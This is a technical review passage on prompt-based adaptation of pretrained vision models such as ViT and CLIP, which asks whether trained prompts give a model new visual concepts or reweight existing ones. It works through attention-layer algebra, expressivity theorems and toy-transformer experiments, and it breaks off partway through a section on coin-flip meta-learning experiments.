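# Whether prompt-based adaptation gives a vision model new concepts or reweights those it has

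## Adaptation by prompts and what counts as a new concept

Prompt-based adaptation fits a pretrained vision model to a new task without changing the model's weights. A developer adds a small set of trainable numbers, called a prompt, to the model's input and adjusts only those numbers until the model's answers on the new task improve. The name comes from the written instructions people give language models, but a trained prompt need not match any word or picture.

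The older method, full fine-tuning, updates all the weights, so each task needs its own copy of the model. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared prompts with full fine-tuning on 24 image-recognition tasks. Prompts did better on 20 of them, although they amounted to less than 1% of the model's parameters.

It is unclear how so few numbers can have such a large effect. They may give the model new visual concepts, such as a response to a texture that did not affect it before. Or the model may already have had the concepts, and the prompt changes only how strongly they activate and how much each contributes to the answer. To tell these apart, we need to know how the model gets from an image to a label and where a prompt can change that process.

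### From image to label

Most of the relevant work concerns the vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A ViT cuts an image into square patches and uses a linear projection to turn each patch into a vector of fixed length. It then adds a position embedding, a vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. In the common version, ViT-B/16, the patches are 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and whose final state serves as the summary of the whole image. Every vector in the sequence is called a token, so ViT-B/16 processes 197 tokens for an image of this size.

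The sequence passes through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the tokens in the sequence, and then a small neural network (an MLP) that processes each token by itself. Both steps add their result to what was there before. If z stands for the tokens entering a layer, and the normalisation steps are left aside, the layer computes:

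z′ = z + attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They look for concepts in its activation vectors, each of which is the stream's value for one token at one layer.

A ViT needs something on top to turn the class token into a label. The model at the centre of the debate, CLIP, does this by way of language. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, give a clear account of it. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and its makers trained both on 400 million pairs of images and captions so that an image and its own caption would end up as similar vectors. To classify an image, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each sentence into a class vector wᵢ, the image encoder turns the image into an image vector f, and CLIP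 compares f with every class vector by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

p(class i) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f) / τ)

The temperature τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images from the task.

CLIP's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes this formula as a linear classifier applied to the image vector, with weights that the text encoder generates. A prompt can therefore change either the image vector or the class weights.

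### Where the prompts go in

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* that researchers use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably. They propose using "visual prompting" for changes to the pixels and "visual prompt tuning" for vectors inserted among the tokens. This report adopts those definitions and uses "prompt token" for any trained vector that joins the sequence.

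The outermost place to add a prompt is the image's pixels. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) trained a frame 30 pixels wide and added the same frame to every image in a dataset. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the frame holds 69,840 numbers. Training changes only these numbers, leaving both of CLIP's encoders and the sentence for each class fixed. Average accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, but results varied widely. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 96.4% on the satellite images of EuroSAT and fell from 79.8% to 78.9% on photographs of food.

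Jia and colleagues instead placed prompt tokens next to the patch tokens, in two variants. In VPT-Shallow, the prompt tokens enter at the first layer and pass through the rest of the network with the other tokens. In VPT-Deep, every layer receives its own set of prompt tokens, which replaces the previous layer's output at those positions. With 50 prompt tokens per set, the shallow variant adds about 38,000 parameters to a ViT-Base of 86 million (0.04%), and the deep variant adds about 460,000 (0.53%). Training fits the prompt tokens and a new linear classifier on the class token, while the transformer stays frozen. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) attributes the change in a layer's output entirely to the interaction between image tokens and prompt tokens in the attention step.

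CoOp, the method of Zhou and colleagues, changes only CLIP's text input. It replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with trainable vectors, 16 by default, each the same length as one of CLIP's word embeddings. Usually all classes share the same vectors, though a variant trains a separate set for each class. Training backpropagates the error through the frozen text encoder and updates only these vectors. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets.

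*MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) adds prompts to both encoders. It puts two prompt tokens into each of the first nine layers of the text encoder and derives the image encoder's prompt tokens from them through a trained linear map, called a coupling function. Training changes only the text prompts and the map. After training, the image encoder receives 18 fixed vectors, two at each of nine layers. *ReBaPL* (2025) still builds on this design, on the grounds that methods that prompt both encoders tend to predict considerably better than those that prompt one.

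| Method | What training changes | Image vector | Class side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prompting on CLIP | One frame of pixel values | Changes | Fixed |
| VPT-Shallow | Prompt tokens at the first layer; a linear classifier | Changes | Trained anew |
| VPT-Deep | Prompt tokens at every layer; a linear classifier | Changes | Trained anew |
| CoOp | Context vectors in the text input | Fixed | Changes |
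| MaPLe | Text prompt tokens in nine layers; the map to image prompt tokens | Changes | Changes |

The table is enough to answer the question for CoOp. Khattak and colleagues point out that CLIP and CoOp produce identical image vectors, since CoOp has no prompts in the image encoder. No visual concept can appear, vanish or fire differently, so any gains from CoOp come from the class side. The question is open only for methods that act inside the image encoder.

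Khattak and colleagues also tested the text and image prompts in their method separately. They trained on half of each dataset's classes (the base classes), tested on those and on the held-back half (the novel classes), and took the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. The mean was 77.56 with prompts in the text encoder alone, 76.68 with prompts in the image encoder alone, and 78.55 with coupled prompts in both. Text prompts cannot change any visual activations, yet they came within a point of the full method, so much of the benefit plausibly requires no change in the visual concepts. But image prompts alone did nearly as well, so these scores cannot show which kind of prompt produces the benefit when both are present.

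### What a concept is, and what would make one new

Reading trained prompts directly does not show what they stand for. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-Layer Concepts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary visual prompts as abstract embeddings that give people little information about the model's decisions. Its own method is easier to interpret because it builds prompts from recognisable image regions, but it does not reveal what ordinary prompts do. Finding that out requires looking at the activations that ordinary prompts produce.

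Researchers here work from the assumption that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. An activation vector of 768 numbers, for example, is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. The larger the vector's component along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, where one activation vector can have a large component along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "symmetry" at the same time, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself.

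This idea, the linear representation hypothesis, holds only in part. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent everything they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some things that way. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others place the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. The weak version has not been refuted, but Lee and colleagues doubt that it counts as a hypothesis, since hardly any finding could refute it. They argue that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

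Whether a probe detects a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a language model on move records of the board game Othello, then tried to recover the board from its activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test for a direction. Probes for "black" against "white" were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Someone who tried only the first pair would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board as a direction. Similarly, a concept may seem absent from a vision model before adaptation because nobody looked for it in the right form.

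Studies of prompting therefore start from a long list of directions learned from the activations, usually by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from the list. People then judge what each direction represents by looking at the images that activate it most. With this list as the reference, a prompt could improve a prediction in different ways.

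In an *activation change*, a concept that the model already has fires more, less, or in other parts of the image. The extreme case is a *recruited concept*, which did not fire for a class before adaptation but does afterwards. For example, a model might have a concept for parallel furrows that fires on ordinary photographs of ploughed fields, but fires on satellite images of farmland only when the prompts are in place. The concept would seem new to someone who looked only at the farmland class, but the model was already using it for other images.

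*Remapping* changes how much each concept counts towards each class but leaves the concepts' activations unchanged. CoOp can only remap. *Reweighting* means activation change and remapping together.

A *new concept* is a direction that carries information after adaptation and that the original model did not use for anything. Adaptation leaves the activation space at 768 dimensions, so a concept can be new only in how the model uses a direction. This standard is demanding because it requires evidence about everything the original model did, including its behaviour on images unrelated to the task.

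### One corrected prediction, three explanations

An invented example shows why a model's outputs alone don't reveal whether a prompt added a concept or reweighted existing ones. Two concepts fire at strengths 2 and 1 for an image whose true class is A. A class's score is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by the class's weight for that concept. Class A has weights (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Class B has weights (0.3, 1.0) and scores 0.3 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 = 1.6, so the model wrongly predicts B.

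| | Concepts fire at | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Activation change: the first concept rises to 3 | (3, 1) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Remapping: A's weights become (0.7, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| New concept: a third one fires and adds 0.4 to A | (2, 1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.6 |

All three repairs give the right answer, so they have the same accuracy, and the last two also give the same scores. A record of which concepts fired, and how strongly, can distinguish them.

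If CLIP's image vector is a sum of concept directions, then the weight a class gives to a concept, as in this example, is the dot product of the concept's direction and the class vector, up to the scaling in the cosine. When researchers identify the concepts at an earlier layer, the remaining frozen layers also lie between the concepts and the score, so remapping can happen there too.

The repairs can give different predictions on other images. For example, an image that belongs to class B might have the two concepts at 2 and 1.3. Before adaptation, B wins by 1.9 to 1.65. After the remapping, A wins by 2.05 to 1.9, so the repair has broken a correct prediction. If the prompt instead raises the first concept by 1, as before, B still wins, by 2.2 to 2.15. A repair that relies on the third concept changes neither score if that concept is absent from the image. With other numbers, different predictions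 could break, but foreseeing which ones would still require knowing which repair took place.

On SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, Bahng and colleagues measured 5.1% accuracy for CLIP with plain sentences, while a linear classifier trained on CLIP's unaltered image features got 65.4%. Much of the information needed to read the digits was therefore already in the features, but CLIP's sentences failed to connect it with the right classes. Fixing that part of the problem requires only remapping. However, the trained pixel frame reached 88.4% with the same sentences. Jia and colleagues saw a similar gap on tasks that involve geometry, such as counting objects, where a new linear classifier alone reached 26.84% and adding deep prompts raised accuracy to 54.98%. In these cases, new weights on the old image vector do not seem to be enough, and the prompts must have altered the activations.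 But the altered activations could come from new concepts or from existing concepts in earlier layers that now affect the final image vector, and the accuracies cannot distinguish between the two.

The answer matters most for predicting where prompting will fail. If prompts only reweight existing concepts, they should fail wherever the pretrained model has no concept that separates the classes, such as when two kinds of tissue differ only in a texture that nothing in the model responds to. More labelled images would not help there, and a developer would do better to train the weights. If prompts can create concepts, the limits are instead the number of examples or prompt tokens, and a poor result may only mean that the developer stopped too early.

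A second kind of failure appears in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), which reported that CoOp's context vectors, fitted to some classes of a dataset, do not carry over to the dataset's other classes. CoOp can only remap existing visual concepts, so damage to those concepts cannot explain this failure. If a prompted image encoder did badly on novel classes, the cause could be either damaged concepts or poor remapping.

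Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that a prompt only reweights concepts the model already has. Bahng and colleagues argue that prompting cannot modify the model's general knowledge base because the parameters stay fixed. This is true of the weights, but activations also depend on the input, and a trained prompt is an input that would not occur in any photograph.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined whether adapting CLIP makes it pick up additional concepts that distinguish the classes, or forms new connections between the concepts it already uses and the classes of the task. They chose MaPLe over CoOp because MaPLe has prompt tokens in the image encoder. They concluded that most of the gain comes from connecting concepts already present in CLIP to the right classes.

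## What a prompt can change in one attention layer

A prompt token can affect the image tokens (here, the patch tokens and the class token) only through attention, because the MLP in each layer processes every token separately. The effect of prompt tokens on a single layer can therefore be derived exactly. The derivation does not cover trained pixel frames, which alter the patches themselves.

### The attention sum with prompt tokens in it

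An attention step has several heads that work in parallel, 12 of them in a ViT-Base. Each head multiplies every token by three frozen matrices, which gives three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output for one token, the head compares that token's query q with the key kⱼ of every token j and exponentiates the result:

eⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √64)

It then divides each exponentiated score by their total, E. This gives the attention weights aⱼ = eⱼ / E, which are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the values vⱼ under these weights:

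t = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

When prompt tokens join the sequence, the same frozen matrices give each prompt token m a key and a value uₘ, and its key gives an exponentiated score gₘ. Call the total of these scores G. The image tokens in this layer keep their own scores and values, but the head now divides by E + G instead of E. If λ = G / (E + G) is the share of attention that the prompt tokens take, the weight of image token j becomes

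eⱼ / (E + G) = (1 − λ) aⱼ

and the output becomes

t′ = (1 − λ) t + λ b, where b = Σₘ (gₘ / G) uₘ

The new output is therefore a blend of the old output t and a mixture b of the prompt tokens' values. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived this form for language models, and *VIPAMIN* (Park and Chung, 2025) uses the same decomposition for visual prompts in a ViT.

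As an example, take three image tokens and one prompt token, with values of only two numbers each.

| | Image token 1 | Image token 2 | Image token 3 | Prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated score | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Weight without the prompt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Weight with the prompt | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Value | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 6) |

The image tokens' scores add up to 8, so a prompt token that also scores 8 takes half the attention. Every image token loses half its weight, and token 1 still gets twice as much as token 2. Without the prompt, the output is 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (2, 1). With it, the output is 0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 6) = (1, 3.5).

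### What the prompt leaves fixed

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, used this algebra to show a limit of prompting. They studied language models with a "prefix", a set of trained vectors placed before the text at every layer, much like the prompt tokens of VPT-Deep. They found that a prefix cannot change how much attention a head gives the content tokens relative to one another, and can only add a bias to the head's output.

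The first part holds for any prompt, however long or well trained. A prompt token with an exponentiated score of 792 would take 99% of the attention in the example and leave the image tokens with 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.0025. The image would hardly affect the output, but the ratios between the image tokens' weights would not change. Training the model's weights can change these ratios, because it can alter the matrices that produce queries and keys. The score of each pair of tokens can then change by a different amount, so token 2 can receive more attention than token 1.

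Petrov and colleagues checked the algebra on the language model LLaMA. They put a prefix of length one before a short text, took one head of the first layer and rescaled its attention over the text so that the weights again added up to 1. The result matched the head's attention without the prefix, and the head's outputs matched the formula's predictions. The claim follows from the definition of attention, so it doesn't depend on this test of one head and one text. The test only confirms that a real implementation obeys the formula.

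The ratios are fixed within each head, but not in the average over heads. Suppose one head gives 0.8 of its attention to an object and 0.2 to the background, and another head does the reverse. On average, the two regions get equal attention. If a prompt takes 10% of the first head's attention and 90% of the second's, the object gets 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 in total and the background gets 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The object now gets nearly three times as much attention as the background, though the ratio within each head is the same. A prompt can therefore favour some existing concepts over others by suppressing the heads that carry the others.

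### One prompt token and several

With one prompt token, b is that token's value, which does not depend on the image. Only its share of the attention, λ, can differ from one image token to another. Suppose a second query in the example above gives the image tokens exponentiated scores of 1, 1 and 6 and gives the prompt token 2. The prompt then takes 0.2 of the attention, and the output moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 1.6). The added term was 0.5 × (0, 6) for the first query and is 0.2 × (0, 6) for this one, so only its length differs. This is what Petrov and colleagues mean by a bias in a constant direction. The total change in the output can still point in different directions, because the prompt also shrinks the old output. Each output moves in a straight line from its old position towards the same point, (0, 6).

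With several prompt tokens, b depends on the query, so the prompts can push different patches in different directions. If a head has two prompt tokens with values (0, 6) and (6, 0), an image token whose query scores them 6 and 2 gets b = 0.75 × (0, 6) + 0.25 × (6, 0) = (1.5, 4.5), while one whose query scores them 2 and 6 gets (4.5, 1.5). But the mixture weights are positive and add up to 1, so b always lies on the line segment between the two values, and no query can produce (6, 6). In general, b stays within the span of the prompt tokens' values. He and colleagues note that the number of prompt vectors therefore limits the rank of the modification.

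With MaPLe's two prompt tokens per layer, b lies on a segment between two fixed points in each head. Across all 12 heads, the prompts' contribution to the 768-dimensional residual stream lies in a subspace of at most 24 dimensions. With 50 prompt tokens, as in the larger VPT configuration, the bound is 600 dimensions.

Trained prompts may use much less than this. Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix of ten vectors for GPT-2 on an emotion-labelling dataset and measured how the last input token's attention to the prefix was distributed among the ten. In the first layer, the distribution hardly varied with the input, so the ten vectors acted almost as one fixed bias. It varied somewhat more in other layers, and in the third layer the shares of three positions varied widely.

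Their explanation is that each trained vector has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that supplies the right direction, and these requirements conflict. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) describes the usual form of prefix-tuning, which avoids this conflict by training separate vectors for the keys and the values. Visual prompt tokens do not avoid it, because one vector produces the query, key and value. Visual prompts therefore plausibly also use less than their full span, though a measurement on GPT-2 cannot establish this.

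### Why the limit does not carry over to the layers above

The theorem compares a layer with and without its prompt, given the same incoming image tokens. In the lowest prompted layer, those tokens are the same as in the original model. In later layers, the prompt has already shifted them, so the queries, keys and values computed from them also differ from the original model's.

Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. If, to keep the formula short, every token in the first layer gives the same share λ to a single prompt token, the score between tokens i and j in the second layer, before exponentiation, is

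new score = (1 − λ)² × old score + λ(1 − λ) × (a part from i + a part from j) + a constant

In token i's softmax over the image tokens, the constant and the part from i are the same for every j, so they cancel. The part from j can differ between tokens, so it can change the ratios of their attention weights. Suppose λ is small enough to leave the old scores almost unchanged, but the prompt's value is large enough for the part from j to multiply the second token's exponentiated score by 4. Exponentiated scores of 4, 2 and 2 then become 4, 8 and 2. The weights change from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to about 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14, so the second token now has the largest weight.

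Even so, the prompt can change less here than training the weights could. In this simplified case, it makes the second token more prominent for every query. It cannot directly give the head a new rule for which kinds of token attend to which others. With MLPs between the layers, the shifts depend on the tokens in more complicated ways, so this description no longer holds.

The theory for language models mostly leaves out another way a prompt can affect a vision model. In the usual language model, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a prompt at the start never receives information from the text. In a ViT, every token attends to every other. Park and Chung point out that prompt tokens therefore collect information from the image, and that in VPT-Shallow they carry it into the next block. There, the prompt tokens' values vary with the image instead of being fixed vectors. The ratios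 among image tokens are still fixed given that layer's inputs, but b can now contain information from the whole image. VPT-Deep uses new prompt tokens at every layer, so it discards what the old ones have collected.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, restate the theorem with these limits built in. For a given query, the total score and the score-weighted sum of values are both sums over the tokens, so adding tokens adds to each sum. The only nonlinear step is dividing the weighted sum by the total score. A prompt therefore acts as a separate branch beside the original attention, and λ sets how much of each branch gets through. Within a layer, a prefix cannot change the ratios among content tokens' attention weights relative to the same layer without the prefix. Relative to the pretrained model, these ratios are fixed only at the lowest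 prefixed layer. Li, Yang and colleagues state that this does not imply there is anything the network as a whole cannot do.

The atlas is a technical report from October 2026, written with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 and checked largely by AI referees. It has not appeared in a journal or at a conference. This matters little for the restatement, because a reader can verify it in a few lines. Li and colleagues credit the gate formula to He and colleagues and the fixed ratios to Petrov and colleagues. Here they mainly add a precise statement of where the result applies.

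### Measured changes in language models

Distinguishing one layer from a whole network resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that the theorem describes shallow transformers but not how prefixes behave in large language models, where they found that attention patterns changed substantially.

They tested this on versions of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with prefixes trained to label emotions in Reddit comments. They extracted the final layer's attention weights for one comment from that dataset and one query from a set of bank customers' questions. After they removed the weights on the prefix and rescaled the rest, the resulting heatmap differed visibly from the original model's.

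This does not contradict the theorem, because the prefixes in all the lower layers have already changed the tokens that reach the final layer. A counterexample would have to show the final layer producing different ratios on the same incoming tokens with and without its own prefix, which the algebra rules out. Wang and colleagues still have a fair objection to using the theorem to explain why prompting fails in deep models. However, heatmaps for two inputs show only that the patterns can change, not how much they usually do.

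For their second measurement, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 18 with and without a trained prefix. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs in their activation spaces, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Change to the model | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| Prefix of 16 vectors | 0.880 |
| Prefix of 32 vectors | 0.824 |
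| Prefix of 64 vectors | 0.796 |
| LoRA | 0.998 |

LoRA trains small additions to the weights, but in this test it altered the activations far less than any of the prefixes did.

A low CKA score can come from the added bias alone. In the first example above, the output moved from (2, 1) to (1, 3.5) while every ratio among the image tokens stayed the same. Wang and colleagues treat the CKA scores as a close approximation of changes in the attention pattern because a prefix modifies nothing outside attention, but this doesn't justify the approximation. Only the heatmaps are direct evidence about attention.

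They instead attribute the weakness of prefixes to a trade-off. The prefix and the input share a fixed total of attention, so lengthening either one reduces the other's share. If all tokens scored equally, MaPLe's two prompt tokens would receive about 1% of the attention alongside the 197 image tokens of ViT-B/16, and 50 prompt tokens would receive about 20%. For two prompt tokens to receive half, each would need an exponentiated score almost 100 times the image tokens' average. Training can raise the scores, but whether trained visual prompts reach a large share has to be measured.

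### What this means for concepts

Suppose that c is the direction of a concept in the residual stream. For simplicity, consider a single head whose output goes straight into the stream z. After the attention step, the concept's strength at an image token is

c · z + (1 − λ)(c · t) + λ(c · b)

The prompt weakens the head's existing contribution to the concept and adds an amount that depends on b. If the head contributed 3 and the prompt takes half the attention, the activation change is a drop to 1.5 when b has no component along c, and a rise to 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 when b has a component of 4 along c.

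The formula does not limit b to directions the model already uses. A head can write only to a 64-dimensional part of the stream, but that part may include directions that no photograph activated before, and a prompt token could place activity there. If λ were the same for every token of every image, this activity would be a constant offset. It would not be a new concept, because it would carry no information about the image.

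But λ varies between image tokens. It rises when a token's query matches the prompt token's key and falls when the query matches the image's own keys better. He et al. use this to compare a prefix with an adapter, a small trained network inserted into a frozen model. On this view, each prompt token works like one hidden unit in an adapter. Its key determines which image tokens it responds to, and its value determines what it adds to them. The word "bias" in the theorem is therefore a little misleading, since the direction can be fixed while the amount depends on the image.

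Li and colleagues show that the varying gate lets a head compute functions that its own weights cannot produce alone. Without a prompt, a head given a single input token puts all its attention on that token, so its output is a linear function of the token plus a constant, whatever its weights. Adding a suitable prompt token makes the attention on the input token depend on the input token itself, so the output is no longer linear. Petrov and colleagues call prefixes strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. This is true of attention patterns within a layer, but retraining one head's weights cannot, in general, reproduce what a prompt does to that head. Li and colleagues leave open whether retraining the whole network could.

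The gate can also make the head output information that it used to discard. Suppose a query matches n patches of an image, each with an exponentiated score of 4 and the same value, while all other scores are negligible. Without a prompt, each matching patch gets a weight of 1/n, and the output is the same for every n. A prompt token with an exponentiated score of 8 gets a weight of 8 / (8 + 4n), which is 0.5 for two patches and 0.25 for six, so the output now depends on n. If the prompt's value points in an unused direction, the output in that direction now encodes the number of matching patches. Fixed attention ratios therefore do not rule out a new concept, although in a real ViT other tokens have non-negligible scores and can already make the output depend on n.

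Such a signal may have little effect on the prediction, because the later layers are frozen and may respond weakly to a direction that was absent from their training inputs. Training may also not produce such signals. In one difficult task that Park and Chung examined, the trained prompts' values lay almost entirely within the space that the frozen attention output already covered.

The MLP that follows the attention step adds another possibility because it is nonlinear. For example, a unit in it might compute max(0, x + y − 3), where x is 2 if a patch is striped and 0 otherwise, and y is 2 if the patch is green and 0 otherwise. This unit fires only for patches that are both striped and green. If a prompt adds 2 to the unit's input for every patch, the unit computes max(0, x + y − 1) and fires for patches that are striped, green or both. The prompt has turned a detector for "striped and green"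 into a detector for "striped or green" without changing any weights. The smoother functions that ViTs use instead of max(0, ·) allow similar shifts.

Whether this counts as a new concept depends on what the unit did before the prompt was added. If the unit already fired for some images, the prompt now activates an existing concept on more images. That is a change in activation, even though the concept's meaning has shifted. If the unit fired for no images and its output direction was otherwise unused, the prompt has created a new concept from a constant bias and a frozen MLP. The single-layer theorem rules out neither case.

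A prompt cannot add new comparisons between patches within its layer. To respond to mirror symmetry, for example, a model must compare a patch on the left of the image with its counterpart on the right. If a head gives the counterpart almost no attention relative to the other patches, a prompt in that layer cannot raise that share. The MLP cannot make up for this, because it can use only what attention has already brought to each token. In the lowest prompted layer, any new concept that depends on several patches must therefore come from information that the pretrained heads already combine.

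## What a frozen network can be prompted to do

The limits on a single attention layer aren't enough to determine what a prompt can do to a whole network. Some researchers study this by training small networks on known tasks and testing which other tasks a prompt can add. Others try to prove that a suitable prompt exists, or that none does. The results seem to conflict. In most of the experiments, prompts bring out what the network learned in pretraining, but several theorems show that a prompt can make a frozen transformer compute almost any function.

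### Skills that pretraining did and did not supply

Petrov and colleagues followed their single-layer theorem with experiments on small transformers. They first trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. When they adapted it to descending order, fine-tuning all the weights gave 85% accuracy, while a prefix of one trained vector gave 0%. The head had originally learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this order, but the prefix left it unchanged.

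Next, they trained a one-layer transformer with four heads on an equal mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the transformer gave each kind of answer about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on the other three to almost zero.

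At the last input digit, where the transformer has to select a task, its activations without a prefix did not predict which kind of answer would follow. With prefixes, the activations formed a separate cluster for each task. Petrov and colleagues infer that the attention step prepares all four answers at once and that the prefix's bias makes the MLP output one of them. If so, the prefix causes an activation change, since the directions that select a task already exist.

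The last of these experiments tested a 40-layer transformer, pretrained on the same four tasks, on tasks it had never seen. It used prefixes of ten vectors.

| Target task | In pretraining | Accuracy without prefix | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up | Yes | 17% | 100% |
| Sort down | Yes | 23% | 100% |
| Add 1 | Yes | 34% | 100% |
| Add 2 | Yes | 25% | 100% |
| Sort up, then add 1 | Only as separate tasks | 0% | 93% |
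| Replace each digit by the number of times it occurs | No | 0% | 1% |

A prefix can therefore combine two learned skills into a task that is new to the network. It failed on the counting task, although a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve that task exactly.

In a four-layer transformer with the same pretraining, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%. The failure was therefore not due to a shortage of trainable parameters.

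Petrov and colleagues explain this by saying that counting requires new attention patterns, which a prefix cannot learn. However, they applied LoRA only to the MLPs, so the query and key matrices stayed frozen in the successful case too. Those matrices could evidently support counting once the MLPs gave them different inputs. A prefix also changes the inputs to later layers, so either no prefix changes them in the right way or training did not find one that does, and the accuracies do not show which. Petrov and colleagues also note that they mostly studied toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

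### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that for any one-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, there is a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can fit.

The two examples pair the same token x₀ with different second tokens and require different outputs at x₀. With a prompt, a head's output at x₀ becomes (1 − λ)t + λb, where t is its output without the prompt and b is a mixture of the prompt tokens' values. The query at x₀ is the same in both examples, so the prompt tokens get the same scores and b is the same, which means only t and λ can differ.

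Suppose t is zero along some direction in both examples, but the frozen MLP gives the right answers only if the head's output along that direction is +1 in the first example and −1 in the second. The prompt contributes λ times b's component along that direction. Because λ is always positive, the component would have to be positive for the first example and negative for the second, but b is the same for both. Adding prompt tokens changes b but doesn't remove the conflict. Wang and colleagues use a more general version of this argument in their proof.

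They also tested three such datasets with tokens of ten numbers. Past a certain prompt length, adding tokens no longer reduced the error. Training the MLP or applying LoRA to it reduced the error to almost zero.

The class token in a ViT is a shared token of this kind. It is identical for every image when it enters the first layer, so b is also identical for every image there. Even with 50 prompt tokens, the prompt can add only one fixed vector to the class token's output in each head of that layer, in an amount that varies with the image. After the first layer, the class token differs between images and the argument no longer applies.

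Wang and colleagues give a weaker result for deeper networks. If every attention block and every MLP reduces the distance between any two inputs, the transformer with its residual connections never maps two different inputs to the same output sequence, so no prompt can fit a dataset that requires identical outputs for different inputs. This matters little for image classification, because the classifier uses only the class token and two images can get the same label even if their output sequences differ. The condition also holds only for prompts of limited norm. When Wang and colleagues trained a prompt for the language model LLaMA-7B, the prompt's norm kept growing until the training loss levelled off.

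### Prompting as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the limits of prompting without reference to attention. They consider a network trained to predict the next item in sequences that come from many different tasks. To predict as well as possible, the network must infer from the sequence so far which tasks are likely, and average their predictions accordingly. If τ stands for a task, x for the sequence so far and s for a prompt placed before it, the ideal prediction is

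P(next item | s, x) = Σ_τ P(next item | τ, x) · P(τ | s, x)

The prompt is extra evidence about the task. It changes how probable each task is, but not what the network predicts for a given task. A task that had probability zero in pretraining keeps probability zero whatever the prompt is.

From this, Genewein and colleagues derive that prompting can be optimal if the target is a single task that had positive probability in pretraining. A long enough prompt can then make the predictor nearly certain of the target. The result assumes an ideal predictor and prompts made of ordinary input items. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a target that does not meet it may still be reachable.

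They tested the account on coin flips, where each task is a coin with its own probability of heads. They trained small transformers, and small LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory), on sequences of 100 flips. The coins' probabilities of heads were spread uniformly between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for such sequences gives heads a probability of

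(k + 1) / (n + 2)

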